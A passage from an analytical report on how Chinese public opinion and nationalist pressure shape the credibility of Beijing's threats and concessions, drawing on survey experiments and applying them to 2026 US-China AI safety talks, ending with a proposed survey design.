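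Highly patriotic citizens were harder to persuade unless the attempt was obvious to them. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that nationalistic viewers changed their minds as readily as others. The obviousness of the attempt may explain the difference, because Pan and colleagues' television segments imitated the country's best-known official news programme, and even the most patriotic viewers could hardly miss where the message came from. The two studies also measured different things. Pan and colleagues asked about policies such as dual citizenship and force against Taiwan, and a person can be very patriotic without holding hard-line views on either.

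Yang and Zhu's hard and soft reports had similar effects on policy preferences, which fits the same explanation. In all three studies, people seem to have responded partly to learning where the government stood.

Some respondents may only have pretended to agree, since people in China sometimes conceal their opinions. Yang and Zhu reply that public conformity is often all that an authoritarian government needs. Their reply works well for protest, because people who feel obliged to agree in a survey will probably not march against the policy. It is weaker in the longer term, because hidden resentment can surface when the government is in trouble for other reasons.

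### How China's neighbours read Chinese anger

Even if Beijing could not persuade an angry public, that anger would not make its threats more credible to foreigners who failed to notice it or thought it was staged. In 2022 Andrew Chubb tested how people in eleven countries interpret Chinese public anger. The Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports the results, based on 10,852 responses from Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam.

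Respondents imagined an accidental collision between a Chinese ship and one of their own country's ships in disputed waters. In India and Kazakhstan, the incident was a clash between border patrols. China first made its threats in private, and respondents estimated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down. They then learned that Beijing had made the crisis public and read about one of three developments: a threatening official statement, a wave of online calls for war, or mass street protests in China. Then they answered the same questions again.

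Respondents' estimates of China's resolve rose in 43% of cases and fell in 39%. The news generally made people think China was less likely to back down and more likely to impose economic punishment. But more people lowered their estimate of the chance that China would use force than raised it. Many thought the official statement was a bluff. In Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, people seemed to see street protests as a way for the government to let its citizens vent their anger.

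The split between 43% and 39% is less striking than it looks, because no group answered twice without receiving any news. People who estimate a probability on a 100-point scale often give a slightly different number the second time, higher or lower. Comparing the three kinds of news is safer. Weiss had argued that street protests should be the most convincing, since they can get out of hand. Most people did take the protests as a sign that China would not back down, but the protests did less than the official statement or the online anger to suggest that it would escalate.

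The news also affected what people wanted their own government to do. Nearly 20% became more supportive of sending military reinforcements, and 17% became less supportive. Chubb concludes that mobilising the Chinese public is more likely to provoke other countries than to deter them, although the difference was small and varied by country. Support for avoiding a confrontation, for instance, rose in Japan and the Philippines but fell in Australia.

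Ordinary citizens do not decide how to respond to a Chinese threat. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, presented a similar crisis to 799 specialists in international affairs from nine countries, including former officials and policy advisers. These specialists took Chinese public opinion much more seriously than ordinary citizens did. When Beijing went public, they consistently raised their estimates of the chance that China would use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. American experts, who had been the most confident that China would give way, were among those who revised their views the most.

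The third premise therefore holds better among experts than among the public. But in Fearon's theory, a government should be more willing to concede when it believes a threat, whereas Chubb's experts became more favourable to a military response and to standing firm under economic punishment. Anger may be part of the reason. Sending reinforcements may also be what a cautious adviser recommends when an attack seems more likely. In either case, Beijing can convince foreigners that it is serious and still not get what it wants.

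Using survey data from the same eleven countries, Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) found in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* that people who dislike China rate its resolve more highly. This is a correlation, so it does not show that dislike makes people see China as more determined. But it means that the foreigners most likely to believe a Chinese threat may also be the least willing to compromise.

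### Do foreigners think dictators pay for empty threats?

Chubb measured whether foreigners thought China would act, but not whether they expected its citizens to punish a leader who failed to act. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) asked Americans about this directly in October 2025. The 1,404 respondents read about an unnamed Country A that objected to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Country A was a democracy in half the versions and a dictatorship in the other half. Its leader either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force if the United States did not withdraw.

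Respondents first said how likely Country A was to attack. After learning that it had done nothing, they said whether they thought its people approved of how its leader had handled the situation.

| | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in expected approval after an empty threat | 27.1 points | 30.0 points |
| Rise in the share who thought an attack likely after a threat | 21.8 points | 23.7 points |

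So Americans expected an empty threat to be unpopular in either kind of country, and they believed the threat about equally in both. Neither difference between the two columns is statistically significant. With about 350 people in each version, the margin of error for the first difference is roughly 10 points, so democracies could still have an advantage of up to 7 points. A large advantage, which Fearon's argument might suggest, is unlikely.

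This partly supports the third premise. Respondents said how they thought the people of Country A would feel, but not whether its leader would care, which is where one would expect a dictatorship to differ from a democracy. They may also have based their answers on how they themselves would feel. And a threat can be believable for reasons unrelated to domestic opinion, such as a leader's concern for the country's reputation abroad, so the table does not show that the result in the first row explains the result in the second.

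Country A was not China either, and Americans know something about China's censorship and nationalism and may have strong feelings about both. In a real crisis, leaders may not think about the other side's public. Takei and colleagues note that, according to historians and political scientists, Khrushchev seems to have paid little attention to what Kennedy would lose at home by backing down over the missiles in Cuba, even though Kennedy had announced the American blockade on television.

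### Boxed in, or in control?

One interpretation of this evidence is that the party has based much of its legitimacy on defending the nation, and the public now holds it to that, which leaves leaders little room to back down. Chinese diplomats routinely tell foreigners that public opinion prevents them from making concessions. For many years Beijing has also suggested that its citizens would force it to respond if Taiwan declared independence.

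The other reading is that leaders manage public opinion and cite it when useful. The party calls its approach "public opinion channelling", a phrase Hu Jintao introduced in 2008 that alludes to flood control. Chubb compares it to a dam with hundreds of sluice gates that officials can open to let anger flow towards a particular dispute.

Two crises on the border with India show how Beijing controls what the public hears about a dispute. In 2017 Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project on land that China and Bhutan both claim. During the 72-day standoff Beijing issued more than 20 official statements and warned in state propaganda that "the public's patience is running short". In 2020, after deadly clashes elsewhere on the border, Beijing tried to keep the public from learning much about the crisis. It publicized the deadly clashes less than the dispute over a road, which suggests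 that popular anger did not dictate its policy.

Beijing also has less public anger to manage than the loudest voices online suggest. In Good Authority's *Nationalism in China is running high. Here's how Beijing reins it in*, Quek describes a survey of 1,485 Chinese citizens in which 70% agreed that avoiding war should be the most important principle of Chinese foreign policy, and only 12% disagreed. A majority favoured higher military spending, but respondents ranked welfare, education and reducing inequality above military strength. Those who were prouder of being Chinese were also more opposed to war. Quek thinks this gives Beijing room to calm a crisis, but he warned in 2020 that constant quarrels with foreign powers and stories of victimhood could use it up.

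However, the evidence that Beijing manages public opinion does not show that the public is powerless. A government that did not care what its citizens thought would have had no reason to play down the clashes of 2020. Censoring news of a retreat avoids disapproval only when the government can hide what happened. A fight on a remote mountain is easier to hide than a tariff that affects millions of businesses or a concession that a foreign president announces on television.

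The best evidence that public opinion limits Beijing would be a concession that China's leaders wanted to make but did not because they feared the public's reaction. Chubb suggests that foreign researchers ask their Chinese contacts for such examples, and ask why the propaganda authorities do not change public opinion if it really stands in the way. These surveys cannot answer either question. Until someone does, it seems safest to assume that public disapproval makes a retreat, especially a visible one, more damaging to leaders but does not rule it out.

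### Why an easy excuse weakens a threat

The same public cannot be easy to placate when a leader wants to retreat and hard to placate when the leader wants to be believed. Anything that reduces the loss from backing down also reduces the reason to think that a leader will not back down. In the earlier notation, if a justification wins back an amount *r* of the audience cost *a*, a leader who has made a public threat fights only when

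***w* > *c* − (*a* − *r*)**

A larger *r* makes this condition harder to meet, so fewer leaders would carry out their threats.

The earlier example shows what this does to a leader's choices. The leader values war at −10, a quiet concession at 0, and an audience cost at −15. Suppose also that the leader gains 10 if the other side gives way. Without an excuse, the leader would rather fight than retreat if the threat fails. With an excuse that wins back 9, the leader would retreat, at −6. If *p* is the probability that the other side gives way, then

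**value of making the threat = 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × value of what the leader does if it fails**

The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance the other side gives way | Value of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| no excuse available | 80% | 6 |
| an excuse that the other side knows about | 20% | −2.8 |
| an excuse that the other side does not know about | 80% | 6.8 |

With a known excuse, the leader does better to stay quiet, for a payoff of 0. The excuse makes it possible to avoid a war but also makes the threat useless. Leaders therefore have to weigh how often they expect to need a way out against how often they expect to need a believable threat. In the summary on Quek's University of Hong Kong page, Quek and Johnston mention evidence that Chinese leaders may prefer more flexibility in a crisis.

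The leader does best in the last row, where the public would accept an excuse but foreigners think it would not. This gives Beijing a reason to exaggerate nationalist pressure, which may be why its diplomats mention it so often. Foreigners can recognize this incentive and read the research on which excuses work. Many of Chubb's respondents evidently suspected a bluff.

Beijing's excuses for backing down do not work in every situation. Quek and Johnston found that approval falls when a leader backs down in the face of American military threats, so a retreat that would be easy to defend after United Nations mediation may be very hard to defend after a public ultimatum from Washington. A foreign government that has seen Beijing excuse several retreats may make a dangerous mistake by assuming that it can always do so.

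The trade-off applies to promises too. Other countries will trust Beijing's public pledge to limit its forces more if breaking it would anger Chinese citizens, and less if the government could easily explain the breach. However, an argument that helps a leader accept a limit need not help the leader abandon it. An appeal to China's peaceful identity could justify signing an arms agreement but would be a poor excuse for breaking one. An appeal to development is less reliable, because a government that accepted a limit for the sake of the economy could later say that the economy required it to abandon the limit.

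## What the findings suggest for presenting concessions on AI risk

As of December 2026, no published survey experiment appears to have asked Chinese citizens to judge a concession on AI. The closest evidence is the Carter Center's question about how China should respond to American chip controls. Only 4% chose negotiation, but the question concerned an American restriction rather than a Chinese one. Any prediction of how the Chinese public would react to such a concession is therefore an inference from experiments on islands, tariffs and peacekeeping.

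### Where the talks stand

*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that American and Chinese delegations at the Beijing summit in May 2026 discussed how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful AI models. By late September the two countries had held a first formal dialogue on AI, as part of a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

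During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". But the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

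US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements a week after the speech still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

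Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the official Xinhua account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

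The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Xinhua account includes Xi's call for human control but no mention of a military agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the summit.

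It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In October the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning would not give a date or say how senior the officials would be, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the business magazine Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

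### Official phrases that could justify a concession

Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a journalist at a press conference on 28 September suggested China had given way. The journalist said that China had long favoured a broad approach to AI governance, with ethical rules and many countries taking part, but that the new mechanism covered only safety and alerts, as the Americans preferred, and asked whether China was changing its position. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had always taken part in AI governance with a "constructive and responsible" attitude, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), he also said that talking to the United States would help AI develop for everyone's benefit and serve a relationship of "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

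Guo neither admitted a concession nor claimed a victory. Of the phrases officials now use, "human control" looks the most promising for defending a concession. A leader who cites it can claim to be following a principle China already holds, as with the appeal to China's peaceful identity that raised approval in the Diaoyu experiment. The phrase also hints at the danger that the agreement would avoid.

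"Fairness and reciprocity" suits an exchange in which both countries give something. The White House titled its own *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September visit "President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China", so it can hardly object to the phrase, and both governments could describe an agreement in the same words.

The other phrases are less reliable. United Nations mediation made a retreat more acceptable in the Diaoyu experiment, but the current AI talks are between two governments, so citing the UN's central role could draw attention to its absence. "Responsible" resembles the "responsible power" justification, which none of the main experiments tested.

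On 16 November Guo's colleague Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said countries should not form closed, exclusive groups. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that she was answering a journalist's question about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries. Chinese leaders could use her words to help justify joining a worldwide agreement, but the words would better justify rejecting one written in Washington.

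### How far the experiments apply to AI

The case for applying the earlier results to AI has three premises:

1. Chinese citizens dislike yielding to the United States, but accept some concessions when the exchange is fair or the reason is good.
2. They would judge a concession on AI in much the same way as one over islands or tariffs.
3. They would hear about it.

The experiments support only the first of these directly.

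Some similarity is likely because the rival is again the United States and the economic stakes are large. In the Carter Center's survey, about 58% of respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's national security partly because of its influence over trade and economics. AI also affects China's standing in the world. In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, so citizens could see a limit on AI as giving up a national goal.

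An AI agreement would not require China to give up land. In Japan, approval was much lower when the government accepted the loss of an island than when it backed down over drone flights, so a Chinese leader would probably keep more approval after conceding on AI than after conceding territory. Most AI agreements also would not require Beijing to abandon a public threat, so any loss of approval would more likely come from the concession itself than from failing to carry out a threat, which is what "audience cost" refers to.

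Many people may not see a safety measure as yielding. When a Chinese leader withdraws ships, Japan gets what it wants, but keeping an AI system from launching missiles by mistake also protects China. People will only see it this way if they believe the danger is real. They know roughly what a war would do to them, but losing control of an AI system is harder to picture.

Because AI is technical, few people would notice an agreement about how to test models, so few could disapprove of it. But those who did hear of it would mostly lack a firm opinion, and might judge it by who had asked for it. In the experiment on China's currency, American threats led respondents to think that the policy Washington wanted would benefit Americans at China's expense. The first widely heard account of an AI agreement could therefore strongly influence public opinion, and it might come from an American official.

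### Four possible concessions

Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch should be the easiest concession to defend. Beijing has not vowed to let machines make the decision. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China was not visibly forced to agree by an American threat. Both countries make the same promise, which is meant to prevent an unintended nuclear war.

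The agreement Bessent described in November is much wider, since it covers every major military action. Some Chinese citizens might think that faster, more autonomous weapons would help China against a stronger military, and see giving them up as a real sacrifice. They might also wonder why they learned of the agreement from an American official.

An incident hotline is an even smaller concession, because China gives up no capability and had not promised to refuse a hotline. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. China can therefore present the hotline as one of several ordinary precautions. The hotline would help avoid misunderstandings, such as one government mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack.

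An agreement to warn each other about problems with AI models would give both countries the same duty, but using it could embarrass Beijing. To warn Washington about a Chinese model, Beijing would have to tell a rival that something had gone wrong. If Beijing sent three alerts and Washington none, the exchange would no longer look equal. Regular test messages, or an agreement to keep individual alerts confidential, would make a real warning less embarrassing.

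Limits on training large models would be much harder to justify to the Chinese public. A limit would conflict with Beijing's stated ambition to lead in AI, although Beijing has not vowed to refuse one. American coercion is also highly visible, because Washington already restricts the chips that Chinese companies need. A Chinese leader who accepted a limit soon after new chip controls would appear to be yielding to them, whatever the real reason.

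A matching limit is also hard to define. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest American training runs use 100 units of computing power and the largest Chinese ones use 40. If both countries freeze at their present levels, each makes the same promise, but China accepts second place for as long as the freeze lasts. If both accept a ceiling of 100, American training runs have to stop growing while Chinese ones can catch up. Beijing could defend the common ceiling as fair much more easily, but an American president who wants to preserve his country's lead would prefer the freeze.

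The appeal to development, which worked in the Diaoyu experiment, could backfire here because limiting AI may slow the economy, whereas avoiding a war protects it. A leader would have to argue that an AI disaster would hurt the economy more than the limit would. Abiri's article suggests that the talks instead cover what developers must do before they release a system, which would be less demanding. Each government could then regulate its own companies, and neither would have to promise to stay behind the other.

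Foreign inspection would probably provoke the most suspicion. Chinese officials have long defended sovereignty and non-interference, so admitting Americans to Chinese data centres would come close to breaking a public commitment. It would look worse if the United States had demanded it under threat of sanctions. Inspections in both countries would be fairer and would protect China, which could otherwise keep to a limit while American companies secretly exceeded it.

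The inspectors' nationality may matter as much as what they inspect. China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. An international body would also fit Beijing's insistence on the UN as the main channel. But respondents in the Diaoyu scenario liked UN mediation as a way for China to settle a dispute, whereas inspectors would be checking whether China had cheated.

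The table compares taking each step with refusing it. "Fair" evidence means at least one experiment in China tested a closely related feature, and "weak" means the prediction is based mostly on reasoning.

| Step by China | Expected approval, compared with refusing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch, promised by both countries | the same or higher | Fair: matched tariff cuts were popular |
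| Incident hotline | about the same | Weak: no experiment on sharing warnings |
| Training limit after an American threat | lower | Fair: people disliked yielding over both islands and tariffs |
| Training limit that both countries accept, without a threat | uncertain | Weak: tariff cuts promise growth, but a limit may slow it |
| Inspection by Americans | lower | Weak: no experiment on inspection |
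| Inspection of both countries by an international body | uncertain, but better than by Americans | Weak: UN mediation is only a loose parallel |

### What each government could say

Beijing can make a later agreement easier by not vowing now never to limit AI. If it expects to accept a limit eventually, it should do so before Washington imposes new penalties. In the 2018 tariff experiment, the least popular outcome was a concession after the tariffs had taken effect. As with tariffs, a joint announcement would be safer than Beijing going first.

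The main lesson for Washington is to avoid presenting safety measures as the result of American superiority. In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were leading the race, Lawder reports. He also said the United States would put its own best practices and "U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". Chinese citizens who heard this could conclude that their government was negotiating from weakness and would end up with American rules.

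Former American officials made a different argument in July, that the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade sceptical Americans, but it also gives Chinese opponents a reason to call the hotline or an inspection a form of spying.

Bessent made both helpful and harmful remarks in his interview on 20 November. He said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that both sides accepted the same rule, and a Chinese leader could repeat both points at home. But he also listed the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip, and said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

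American officials cannot stay silent, because they have their own public to convince. Bessent's phrase of 10 November, "balance and reciprocity", would let them claim a good agreement without making it look like a Chinese defeat. They could also keep chip controls separate from the safety talks. Washington may have security reasons for the controls, but publicly threatening to tighten them unless China accepted a training limit would make the limit harder for Beijing to defend. Offering to relax them in return would make it easier to defend. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

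Beijing may find it easy to drop a pledge that it can easily excuse to the public, especially if it has defended the pledge on economic grounds. "Human control" is a more durable reason because the danger remains the following year, but the term is so vague that officials could say almost any system complies. A precise pledge would help, such as one that states how much computing power a company may use and for how long.

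### Would citizens punish a broken AI pledge?

Li and Chen's peacekeeping experiment is the closest comparison to an AI pledge, because China had volunteered to cooperate and no territory was at stake. Disapproval was about 7 percentage points higher when the government broke its promise than when it kept it. If Chinese citizens saw an AI pledge in the same way, breaking it would modestly increase disapproval of the government.

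One reason to expect a smaller loss of approval from breaking an AI pledge is that China might be letting down the United States, rather than the United Nations as in the peacekeeping scenario. People who dislike a broken promise may still enjoy seeing their government defy a rival. In the August 2018 tariff experiment, the share of satisfied respondents was about 19 percentage points higher when China held firm than when it conceded at once. That figure can't simply be subtracted from the peacekeeping result, because the two come from different surveys, but breaking an AI pledge to Washington could conceivably raise approval.

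A promise to send peacekeepers also differs from a training limit, which is a promise to refrain from doing something. When researchers repeated an American experiment in 2021, respondents did not punish a leader who had promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. If Chinese people react similarly, they may be more forgiving of a government that exceeds a limit than of one that fails to send help.

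Finally, every participant in the peacekeeping experiment knew that the government had broken its word. A secret training run might never become public, and censors could remove foreign reports of it, so the overall loss of approval would be smaller than in the experiment.

To enforce an AI agreement between China and the United States, foreign governments should therefore rely on inspection and on the benefits China would lose by leaving, rather than on Chinese public opinion. Public disapproval might help more if Beijing made its pledge to the United Nations, since breaking it would let down many countries and be harder to present as standing up to Washington.

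### An experiment on AI concessions

A single survey could test most of these predictions. Respondents would read that the United States had asked China to limit the training of its largest AI models for two years, and each would then read one of eight endings. If an ending did not include an American limit, the text would say that the United States had not accepted one, so that respondents would not have to guess.

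| What respondents read | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. China refuses | – | – |
| 2. China accepts and gives no reason | 1 | cost of yielding |
| 3. China accepts after the US threatens tighter chip controls | 2 | effect of visible coercion |
| 4. China accepts after vowing that it never would | 2 | audience cost |
| 5. China accepts, saying that AI must stay under human control | 2 | effect of this justification |
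| 6. China accepts, saying that it is acting as a responsible power | 2 | effect of this justification |
| 7. Both countries accept the same limit, and China keeps to it | 2 | effect of a matched and kept agreement |
| 8. Both countries accept the same limit, and China later exceeds it | 7 | inconsistency cost |

The main outcome would be the share of respondents who approve of how China handled the matter, measured with a question modelled on Quek and Yeung's. Respondents could then say how weak China looked and which country gained more, which would help to explain the result.

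The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates in two groups, then

**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For an 8-point difference between 46% and 54%:

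**7.84 × (0.2484 + 0.2484) ÷ 0.08² = 7.84 × 0.4968 ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 609**

Eight groups of about 600 would require about 4,800 respondents, fewer than the 5,375 Li and Chen surveyed. If breaking an AI pledge raised disapproval by the same 7.4 points as breaking the peacekeeping promise, and lowered approval by as much, a survey of this size would have about a 73% chance of detecting the effect. It would be too small to rank the two justifications unless their effects differed widely. Researchers with less money could keep only the first three endings and the seventh, which would show whether coercion and matching affect approval of an AI concession as they seem to in disputes over islands and tariffs.
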